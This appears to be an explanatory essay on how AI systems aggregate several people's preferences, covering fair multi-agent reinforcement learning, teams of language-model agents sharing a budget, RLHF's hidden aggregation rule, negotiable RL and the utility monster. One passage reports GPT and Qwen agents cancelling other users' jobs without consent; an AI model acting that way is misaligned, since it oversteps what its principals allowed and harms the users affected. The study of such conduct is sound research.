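When the controller has to learn how its environment works, Ju and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far it falls short of the best plan. The average shortfall per episode is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes roughly halves it. But the bound contains the factor ε^(−α), where ε is the smallest return any agent can have. If ε is 0.01, the factor is 100 for the Nash product (α = 1) and 10,000 at α = 2. Their experiments cover only randomly generated environments, so they provide little evidence about practical tasks.

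A similar difficulty arose in experiments with neural networks. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains agents one after another, with each accounting for the changes already made. When an action benefits an agent, the method divides the benefit by the agent's expected return raised to the power α. At α = 1, this is the same ratio the mobile scheduler uses. In two games about shared apple orchards, higher values of α mostly gave a more even harvest. Above 1, training often became unstable, which the paper attributes to the objective depending heavily on the worst learners. At α = 1.5, a benefit to an agent with a tenth of another's return is weighted about 32 times as heavily, and so are errors in estimating that benefit.

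The method comes with a proof that, in its idealised form, the score never falls during training and the agents approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the score by changing its behaviour alone. That doesn't rule out starvation. On Jiang and Lu's grid, suppose that one agent sits on the resource and the other three stand still. If the holder leaves, nobody takes its place and the score falls. If another agent tries to enter, the square is occupied. An improvement takes two agents changing together. (The proof assumes that every agent keeps acting at random now and then, which makes this trap easier to escape but doesn't guarantee it.)

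The objective itself also has a weakness, because Xu and colleagues add a constant ν to every return to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In the example of the assistant's hour, the Nash product then becomes (ν + 10*x*)(ν + 1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0.5 + 0.45ν. The second person gets three minutes instead of thirty when ν = 1, and nothing when ν is above about 1.1. The constant can therefore bring back the starvation that the logarithm was meant to prevent, unless it is small compared with the returns.

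In some experiments, agents trained to maximise the Nash product have achieved a higher sum of rewards than agents trained to maximise the sum itself. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), Xu, Braud and colleagues had seven agents play CleanUp, a game in which apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean. Agents trained on the sum collected about 40 apples per episode, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. Agents trained on the Nash product collected about 120 and shared them fairly evenly.

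The first group had not maximised the sum, since 120 is more than 40. The paper's explanation is that an agent trained on the sum receives the same reward for another's apple as for its own, so it is rewarded even when its own actions contributed nothing. The Nash product reduces this noise in the learning signal by giving less weight to agents that already do well. In the *α-fair* paper, which uses stronger training methods, alpha-fair agents collected only minimally more apples in CleanUp than agents trained on the sum. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if failed learning caused most of the original gap.

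### One language model for each user

The agents that share a budget or a calendar are now often language models, which take their goals from written instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does better with one agent serving all users or a separate agent for each. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes awaiting release. Groups did worse with separate agents in every setting, even when the agents could message each other.

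The gap was widest for the computing budget, where 4 to 16 researchers have more jobs than the budget covers. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible value. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64 per cent, a team that could exchange messages scored 30 per cent, and a team that couldn't exchange messages scored 7 per cent.

In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that together need 288 million tokens (the units of text that a language model produces), but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and run side by side. If no agent stops any of them, the budget runs out about a third of the way through, before any job finishes. Each researcher ends up with nothing, which is the worst outcome under the sum, the Nash product and maximin. An agent has to cancel jobs to prevent this, but the share of Claude Sonnet 5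 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

Adding a team leader helped at every team size. The most successful leaders had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, with a note that a zero allocation was "a normal, defensible outcome". Their teams beat the single agent when there were four or eight users. The comparison is not quite even, because the single agent had instructions to do its best for everyone. The score is also a total, so a plan that gives one researcher nothing can still get the maximum score. That seems right for the researcher who said her job could wait until Friday. It would be harder to defend if the same person came last every night, which a single night's score cannot show.

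Some teams raised the total in ways that left a member worse off. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it.

For the group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues measured whether the final order respected one particular user's request, rather than measuring a total. A single agent respected the request about twice as often as a team did. Members of the team nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order had often not yet read the message. Blocking the order until that agent had read all its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46 per cent for simply running them again. The fix changed when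 agents could act, but not how their users' interests were aggregated.

Similar agents can also interfere with each other because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents had eight jobs to complete. When each agent was given a different number, the average number of completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number did not have this effect, so the improvement came from having something to tell the agents apart.

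*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 copies of a GPT model chose daily between two identical roads. When the agents learned which road had been less crowded the day before, their journeys averaged 64 minutes. Adding a warning that other drivers might follow the same tip led about 96 per cent of them to take one road and raised the average to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the busier road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few switched.

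In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. The average for the whole group was 71 minutes, compared with 95 for groups made up only of agents, but most of the improvement went to the five people.

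## Language models trained on pooled human preferences

Developers usually train one language model for everyone, so they have to combine people's preferences during training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. RLHF contains an aggregation rule, even though nobody who uses it has to write one down. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this rule "the hidden ballot in the loss function", where the loss function is the formula that fits the model to the comparisons.

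### How training turns comparisons into one reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train the model on good examples of the task. They then have it produce pairs of answers, ask people which in each pair is better, and fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, to their choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

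The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has only one reward for each answer, so it treats a disagreement between people as if one undecided person had made all the choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

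Suppose nine people each get 1 unit more satisfaction from A than from B, a tenth gets 20 units more from B than from A, and each chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Total satisfaction favours B by 20 to 9. But each of the nine chooses A 73 per cent of the time and the tenth almost always chooses B, so A wins 66 per cent of the comparisons and its learned reward is about 0.65 higher than B's. If the tenth person got only 5 units more from B, total satisfaction would favour A by 9 to 5, but A's share of the comparisons would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

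So pooled labels come close to counting votes. They add up satisfaction only when preferences are very weak, because the formula is almost a straight line near zero. There, the chance of choosing A is about one half plus a quarter of the strength of the preference for A. The curve flattens as preferences get stronger, and once people choose consistently, caring more about the answer doesn't change their labels.

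Maximising the sum leaves each of the nine 1 unit worse off, while following the labels leaves the tenth person 20 units worse off. A designer who doesn't want one person to outweigh nine may prefer the vote. But a designer who wants the highest total can't get it by applying a different formula to the pooled labels, because they contain almost no trace of the tenth person's 20-unit loss.

The penalty in the third step affects how often the finished model gives answer A. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A model that initially gave each answer half the time gives A 66 per cent of the time when λ = 1, matching the labels. When λ = 0.1, it gives A about 99.9 per cent of the time, so the tenth person almost never gets the answer they want.

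### Answering as a random labeller would

Wojtowicz and colleagues study models that choose between two options with the fitted probabilities, as in the case where λ = 1. They describe what such a model does for people with an impact vector. For each question *z*, let α(*z*) list the differences between the two options' features, such as how much longer or warmer the first one is, and let *p*(*z*) be the chance that the model picks the first option. The impact vector is the average, over the questions people ask, of

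(*p*(*z*) − ½) α(*z*).

The impact vector ψ measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. If θ(*n*) lists how much person *n* values each feature, that person's welfare is the dot product θ(*n*) · ψ. The sum of everyone's welfare is also linear in ψ, so the model that maximises it has its impact vector at a corner of the set of possible impact vectors.

RLHF instead gives the model the same impact vector as a procedure that picks a labeller at random for every question and copies that labeller's choice. This is because, at the best fit to the labels, the average of α(*z*) times the gap between the labellers' choice frequency and the model's probability is zero. The result holds only if the training questions resemble those the model later receives. If labellers always choose the option they prefer and everyone is equally likely to label any question, copying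 a random labeller is a random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides.

With the ten people above, a model that gives A 66 per cent of the time leaves each of the nine about 0.16 units better off than a coin toss would and the tenth about 3.2 units worse off, so the total is 1.7 units lower. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose any share of the attainable total when a few people with strong preferences face many with weak ones. They found smaller losses in four sets of real choices: 16 per cent for kidney allocation, 26 per cent for language model answers, 31 per cent for food donations and 42 per cent for trolley problems. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower.

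One advantage of a random dictatorship is that nobody gains by lying about which option they prefer. But real labellers are less consistent than the theory assumes, so they can gain influence by choosing their preferred option more often. If the nine people in the example chose A every time instead of 73 per cent of the time, A's share of the labels would rise from 66 to 90 per cent.

### How much satisfaction the labels can lose

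Gölz and colleagues study how far a training method can fall short of the highest average satisfaction. They measure satisfaction from 0 to 1 and use a number β for how reliably people's choices follow it. The strength of a preference is β times the difference in satisfaction. A method's distortion is the best attainable average divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. For the ten people, β could be 20, with differences in satisfaction of 0.05 and 1. If each person gets no satisfaction from their less preferred answer, the best attainable average is 20/9, or about 2.2, times the average from a model that always gives A.

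Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10. The proof uses a population whose labels are uninformative. Let β be 10, and suppose that 4.8 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group chooses almost perfectly consistently, and the large group leans very slightly the other way, so every comparison splits 50:50. The special answer would give an average satisfaction of 0.048, five times as much as any other. But the labels look the same whichever answer is special, so with many answers a method could find it only by luck.

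One method attains this bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't assign rewards. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. The proof that this works needs one inequality. If a user's satisfaction with two answers is *u* and *v*, the chance of choosing the first exceeds one half by at most

β(*u*/4 − ℓ*v*), where ℓ = (1/(1 + e^(−β)) − ½)/β.

The Nash mix wins at least half its comparisons with every rival, including the mix with the highest average satisfaction. Averaging the inequality over users and answers therefore gives 0 ≤ S(Nash)/4 − ℓ S(best), where S is average satisfaction. So S(best)/S(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

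This is the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't recover the missing information about how strong each preference is. Nash learning without a penalty also gives A every time when A and B are the only options, because A wins 66 per cent of the comparisons.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If the model can move any distance from its starting point, its worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, twice the unavoidable amount, and never more than D(β)². If the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In one example, β is 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0 and *c* at 1, but 2 users in 10,000 value only *b*. Almost all the comparisons involve *c*, which the model can hardly ever produce. Against *c*, *b* wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and *a* only 2.2 times. RLHF therefore gives *b* the higher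 reward and favours it, which leaves the majority with almost nothing, although *a* would give 500 times the average satisfaction.

That example requires people to compare answers that are very different from the model's own. In the procedure described above, the model produces the answers that people compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can go when the compared answers match the model's own. Their conclusion is also in dispute, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

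### Different answers for different groups

A method can have low distortion for the whole population and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this with an algorithm that gives different groups different answers, which a service can do if it knows something about its users. With enough comparisons, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the bound D(β) for every group on a list at the same time.

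Overlapping groups make this difficult. A coffee expert with children belongs to two groups but receives one answer, and training separately for each combination of *K* groups could mean solving 2^*K* problems. The algorithm instead keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for their groups. After every comparison, it adjusts the mixes and their weights. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches the ideal value of 1.

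Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random did better than Nash learning, at 1.12. Methods that learned one mix for everybody raised average satisfaction above the random level but lowered satisfaction for several groups.

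Giving people different answers removes much of the conflict when an answer affects only the person who reads it. Nine people who prefer A can have A, and a tenth who prefers B can have B. This approach can't settle who should receive a kidney, or any other question where one decision applies to everyone.

### Maximin over groups

Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximin for a single shared model. Their method groups users by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the model to raise that reward.

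They support the proposal with what they call an impossibility result. A group's alignment gap is how much worse the model trained on pooled labels scores on that group's own reward than a model trained for that group alone. Under their assumptions, the gap has a lower bound proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The bound is therefore largest for a small group with unusual preferences. But when groups want different things, any single model, including one trained with maximin, leaves a gap for at least one of them. The theorem is a reason to doubt that one reward can represent everybody, but it doesn't establish which rule should replace it.

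In the larger of their experiments, they trained the language model Tulu2-7B and used GPT-4 both to imitate the users and to judge the results. The table covers one pair of groups with different tastes. Reward accuracy is how often the reward model predicted a group's choices, and win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's taste, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

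| Training | Reward accuracy (first group, second group) | Win rate (first group, second group) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, groups equal | 67%, 70% | 56.0%, 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 73%, 49% | 57.8%, 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72%, 45% | 54.8%, 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 72%, 42% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Maximin | separate rewards | 57.5%, 60.0% |

Under 10-to-1 pooling, the reward predicted the smaller group's choices worse than chance, so training on it pushed the model away from what that group wanted. In two other pairs of groups, the smaller group's win rate was about 46 and 45 per cent under 10-to-1 pooling and about 56 per cent under maximin. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the smaller group gained at least 10 points under maximin in all three pairs.

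Surprisingly, maximin left the larger group no worse off in these comparisons, whereas in the example of the assistant's hour it reduced the first person's satisfaction by nine tenths. Perhaps the groups' wishes were largely compatible, as they clearly were in a smaller experiment with film reviews, where 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. The pooled model wrote long positive reviews, while the maximin model wrote short positive ones, which satisfied both groups.

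Adding up separately learned rewards might also have produced short positive reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test that, so their results don't show whether the improvement came from maximin or from learning each group's rewards separately. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that separate reward learning reduced the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment, which suggests that it accounts for at least part of the improvement.

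Maximin can also fail because training doesn't reach its objective. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied the smaller group's share of the population in a similar test with reviews. The maximin method served that group worse as its share shrank, and brought it near parity only when the share reached about 20 per cent. A rare group supplies few labels from which to learn its reward. In *APPA* (2026), training on the minimum produced fairly equal scores across groups, but the worst-served group still scored lower than under a rule that adapted the groups' weights during training. Jiang and Lu's agents on the grid had the same problem.

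### A floor under each person

A welfare floor is a less demanding protection than maximin. The designer maximises the total while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a set level. In the example of the assistant's hour, if the second person's satisfaction must be at least ⅓, they get 20 minutes. The outcome is about (6.67, 0.33), with a total of 7.

The floor acts as extra weight on the person it protects. Here it has the same effect as raising the second person's weight from 1 to 10, which gives every split of the hour the same weighted total, and then choosing the split that just meets the floor. The extra weight of 9 is also the rate at which raising the floor lowers the original total, so raising it by 0.1 lowers that total by 0.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the general version for AI models. With floors in place, the best model still maximises a weighted total, and only people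 who would otherwise fall below their floors receive extra weight.

They tested welfare floors on 2,387 people's comparisons of language model answers. They estimated each person's preferences over 15 features of the answers, then calculated everyone's welfare under several ways of training a model. Maximising total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would. A floor at the coin-toss level prevented this, but it lowered average welfare more than looser floors did. Most of the loss came from a small number of people whose floors were binding, and everyone else would have done better without those people in the data.

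The researchers calculated these results from estimated preferences and did not train a language model on the floors. The estimates predicted about three quarters of the choices held back for testing. Estimates of how much each person's inclusion affected the others were much less reliable. When the researchers split each person's comparisons into random halves, the estimates from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.39. Some of the people whose protection seemed to reduce others' satisfaction so much may have had preferences that the method measured badly.

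### Objections to maximin and to floors

Maximin ignores how many people are in the worst-off group and how much the others give up for it. Suppose 999 people have a satisfaction of 0.90 and one has 0.10. If a change to the model would raise that person to 0.11 and lower everyone else to 0.12, maximin requires the change. A designer could protect only groups above a certain size, but that would leave out people whose preferences nobody else shares. Another option is to maximise total satisfaction while guaranteeing each person a minimum level, or floor. With a floor of 0.10, the one person already has the guaranteed minimum, so this rule rejects the change because it lowers the total.

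An extreme person can also distort the outcome through the units of measurement. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's reward numbers can change which policy has the highest sum, though it doesn't change which policy is best for that person. They prefer rules based only on how each person ranks the possible policies. Comparisons between answers don't provide a common unit either, because they don't distinguish someone who chooses consistently from someone who cares a lot. Maximin depends on the units as much as the sum does, but some floors don't. "No worse than a coin toss" and "no loss greater than 5 per cent of your own best case" both mean the same thing when a person's numbers are ten times larger. Maximising the total above these floors still requires a common unit.

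Floors for different people can conflict. In the example of the ten people, no model can make both sides better off than a coin toss, because each extra chance of A helps the nine and hurts the tenth. A floor at the coin-toss level is always possible, since a model that tosses coins meets it. In this case no other model does, and its total is 5.5 units lower than that of always choosing B. Floors reduce the total less when people can lose on one question and win on another. The highest floor that everyone can have at once is the maximin value, and at that level the total only breaks ties between maximin solutions. A designer can set any common floor up to that level, and so can choose anything between the plain sum and maximin.

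Random choice is a low standard, though. Brodkey and colleagues also tested their method on six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. Choosing among them at random gave a wrong answer a third of the time, and a minimum set at that level would guarantee users nothing better.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also accept that setting the floor concentrates power in whoever does it, but reply that RLHF already gives people different weights through the choice of labellers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly points out that training on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that whose interests count is a question of governance,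 and that the people affected need ways to contest the answer. A published floor is easier to contest than weights that depend on who happened to label the data.

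## An AI that acts for two owners who disagree about the facts

In the weighted totals described so far, the weights stay fixed once set. Harsanyi's theorem also produces fixed weights, but it requires everyone to have the same beliefs about what will happen, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops that requirement and considers two parties who jointly own a machine, such as a couple with a household robot, or two countries that would otherwise race to build rival AI systems. If the parties disagree about the facts and each judges the machine's plan by its own beliefs, a Pareto optimal plan shifts weight towards the goals of whichever party makes better predictions. The other party can end up with almost nothing, even though it gladly agreed to the deal.

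### A bet over a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a satisfaction of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, so both prefer it to splitting.

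A robot that maximises a total with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. It gives Alice the whole cake only if she has at least two thirds of the weight, and the same goes for Bob. Seeing the colour doesn't change the weights, so the robot can't favour Alice in one case and Bob in the other. (At exactly two thirds it could use the colour to break a tie between splitting and giving one person everything, but the other person would then expect at most 20.)

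### Why the weights have to move

Deriving the general result takes three steps. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two parties' expected utilities from a policy, each calculated from that party's own beliefs.

1. The machine can choose at random between policies at the start, so the attainable pairs (E₁, E₂) form a convex set. A Pareto optimal pair lies on the edge of this set, where a straight line touches it. There are therefore weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ for which the policy maximises *w*₁E₁ + *w*₂E₂.
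2. Let *h* be a sequence of observations that the machine might make, and let P₁(*h*) and P₂(*h*) be the probabilities that the parties gave it at the start, taking the machine's actions as given. Each party's expected utility is an average over these sequences, weighted by its own probabilities. The score is therefore the sum over *h* of *w*₁P₁(*h*)E₁(*h*) + *w*₂P₂(*h*)E₂(*h*), where E₁(*h*) and E₂(*h*) are what the parties expect once *h* has happened.
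3. What the machine does after seeing *h* affects only the term for *h*. At that point it must therefore choose the action that maximises

*w*₁P₁(*h*) · E₁(*h*) + *w*₂P₂(*h*) · E₂(*h*).

So each party's current weight is its starting weight times the probability it gave to what the machine has observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(*h*) and P₂(*h*) are equal and cancel out, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

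The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Critch notes that the machine behaves as if it were unsure which of two worlds it is in, where each world follows one party's beliefs and only that party's goals count. It therefore treats evidence about the facts as evidence about whose goals to serve.

Suppose the machine checks a yes-or-no signal ten times. The first party gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 each time, and the second party gives it 0.5. If their weights start equal, each "yes" multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After ten "yes" answers, the ratio is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. The machine would then deny the second party 350 units of satisfaction to give the first party one more.

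The second party did not expect this. It expected about five "yes" answers and five "no" answers, which would have put it ahead by about 165 to 1, since each "no" multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The first party expected nine "yes" answers, which would have put it ahead by about 40 to 1. When they signed, the first party put its chance of finishing with the larger weight at 93 per cent, and the second party put its own at 95 per cent.

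The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights. Critch points out that serving only the first party is also Pareto optimal, and equal weights don't guarantee a deal that both sides would accept. For example, if Bob thought the two colours equally likely, a robot with equal starting weights would split a red cake but give Bob all of a green one. Alice would expect only 18 from this deal, so she would do better to insist on a split whatever the colour.

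Economists had already found this pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto optimal allocation, a trader's long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Their draft *The Market Organism* (2006) describes a case in which the traders' shares of total wealth change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Among equally patient traders, those with less accurate beliefs eventually lose everything.

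### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent that follows the rule (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018). It moves around a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple grid world, with two kinds of goal. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five takes the agent to the wrong square. The researchers computed the agent's policy in advance, using a planning method that approximates the best policy from 331 sample beliefs.

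The agent first ran in a world where moves always succeed. It set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned round and went to goal 1. Each success multiplies the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes raise it about sixfold.

In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the first party's weight, because zero times any probability is still zero. Under this rule, a party that claims to be certain of something permanently loses all its weight if it is wrong.

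Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing party expected to do at each point on the agent's path, since a party that expects to lose may be tempted to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point, using the losing party's beliefs. In the first world, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned round, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first party's expectations collapsed after one move.

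These runs confirm that the algebra works as derived, but they are little evidence of how real owners would behave. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer doubts that people would accept a Pareto optimal deal that is unfair to them over a fairer one that isn't Pareto optimal. Another objects that the work isn't reinforcement learning, because the agent plans from models it already has rather than learning by trial and error.

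### Is it only a lost bet?

The defence of the rule is that both parties agreed to it, each expecting to gain. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare it to a bet on the year of Michael Jackson's birth, which can appeal to two people even if neither has any other use for the answer. Refusing such bets makes the deal less attractive to each side and so more likely to fall through, and the parties may then build competing machines.

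But Alice and Bob can't both get the gains they expected from the bet. Whatever colour the cake is, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30, whereas splitting it gives a total of 40. They would still have chosen the bet if they had used the Nash product or maximin instead of the sum. The product of their expectations is 729 for the bet and 400 for the split, and the minimum is 27 for the bet and 20 for the split. All three rules favour the split when applied to what Alice and Bob actually receive. The problem is how satisfaction is measured, since each expectation relies on beliefs that contradict the other's.

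*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test for such cases. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails because no such belief exists. If both thought the chance of red was *p*, Alice would prefer the bet only if 30*p* was above 20, and Bob only if 30(1 − *p*) was above 20, and no value of *p* satisfies both. The test still allows some deals between people who disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an inventor gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success and an investor gives it 30 per cent. He can still fund it in return for half the profit, because the deal spreads a risk and would appeal to both of them even if he shared her optimism.

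The cake bet is wasteful even if one party's beliefs are right. If the chance of red is 90 per cent, the bet gives Alice 27 on average and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake 70 per cent of the time and split it otherwise. Alice would still average 27, but Bob would average 6. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result for markets. An allocation that is Pareto optimal by traders' conflicting beliefs is not Pareto optimal under any single true set of probabilities, as long as the traders who disagree all consume something.

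Their simulations also show how a small error adds up. One trader put the chance of an event at 55 per cent when it was really 50 per cent, and traded with someone who had it right. Over 100 periods, the mistaken trader's consumption fell on average from 49 to 43 per cent of the total. The trader put this down to bad luck and still expected to prosper. Under Critch's rule, the same disagreement would typically produce a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 after 100 observations and 150 to 1 after 1,000, a number of observations that a machine could make in an afternoon.

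A party may also lose influence over matters it never meant to stake. Suppose two countries share a system that runs their reservoirs and their hospitals, and they disagree about next year's rainfall. The rule gives each country one weight for everything the system does, so the country with the less accurate rain forecast loses influence over the hospitals too. In Filan (2020), an interview about the work, Critch says that the theorem is partly a negative result and not a recommendation. Critch warns that someone could simply run the formula, and people could find that they had unwittingly agreed to something that hurts them.

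### What protection would cost

The owners could agree on a minimum weight for each party, but that wouldn't necessarily guarantee each of them some cake. If Bob is guaranteed a fifth of the weight, Alice still has more than two thirds when the cake is red, so she gets all of it. Any minimum above one third makes the robot always split the cake, which lowers what each owner initially expects from 27 to 20. They could instead guarantee the loser something by having the robot split the cake some of the time. If it splits the cake half the time, the loser averages 10 and each owner initially expects 23.5.

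Minimum weights work more smoothly when the parties share something divisible. Suppose the machine has one hour to divide after the ten yes-or-no observations, and each party's satisfaction is the logarithm of the time it gets. The best division is then proportional to the weights. The table shows the effect of guaranteeing each party a minimum share. Its last two columns give the fixed share of the hour that each party, given its initial beliefs, would have considered as good as the deal.

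| Minimum share | Second party's time after ten "yes" answers | Value to first party | Value to second party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 seconds | 86% | 84% |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 81% | 79% |
| 25% | 15 minutes | 71% | 70% |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |

Without a minimum, both parties think the deal is worth more than four fifths of the hour, which is possible only because they disagree about the facts. A 10 per cent minimum lowers each party's estimate by about five percentage points and gives the loser 36 times as much time.

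A right to renegotiate can reduce the deal's value much more. Suppose either party can reset the weights to equal whenever its own share falls below 10 per cent. The deal is then worth 54 per cent of the hour to the first party and just under 50 per cent to the second, because both expect a reset to cancel the winning side's gains most of the time. A clause that required both parties' consent would not reduce the deal's value, but they would have no reason to use it unless something other than the machine's observations changed their beliefs. After any sequence of observations, the plan is still Pareto optimal by their updated beliefs, so every change makes at least one of them worse off. Critch and Russell accept that the scheme works only if the parties keep to the contract after its bets have been settled.

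Slowing the shift protects less than limiting it. If the machine used the square root of each probability, ten "yes" answers would give a ratio of 19 to 1, but twenty would bring it back to 357 to 1. Blume and colleagues draw the same distinction for markets, where a borrowing limit caps what a trader can lose, while a transaction cost only slows the losses.

In the interview, Critch favours having the parties share information before and during the deal. On this view, a machine should leave people's preferences alone, but evidence can correct their beliefs. Whatever probability of a red cake Alice and Bob agreed on, at least one of them would prefer the split to the bet. The theorem assumes that they have already heard each other's views and still disagree, which is a strong assumption if one of them has seen something that the other hasn't. Critch's paper leaves open how to arrange such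 exchanges and stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs to get a better deal. By the time of the interview, three years later, individual researchers had shown interest but had done little follow-up work.

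## One claimant whose preferences outweigh everyone else's

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice by other people than they lose. Nozick objected that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", because this would maximise total utility.

The first person in the example of the assistant's hour is a small utility monster. Maximising total satisfaction gives each unit of a resource to whoever gains most from it, however many other claimants there are. Suppose a monster and a thousand people share 1,000 sacks of grain. Each person gains 1 unit of satisfaction from a first sack and less from every later one, while the monster gains 2 units from every sack. The total is highest when the monster gets all 1,000 sacks, even though it gains only twice as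 much from each as a person would from their first. As the blog post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* points out, the usual utilitarian case for sharing relies on diminishing returns, which the monster does not have.

### Is the monster conceivable, and is its claim wrong?

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can really imagine such a being. For the total to be at its highest while billions of people are left wretched, the monster's life must be millions of times as good as the best life anyone knows.

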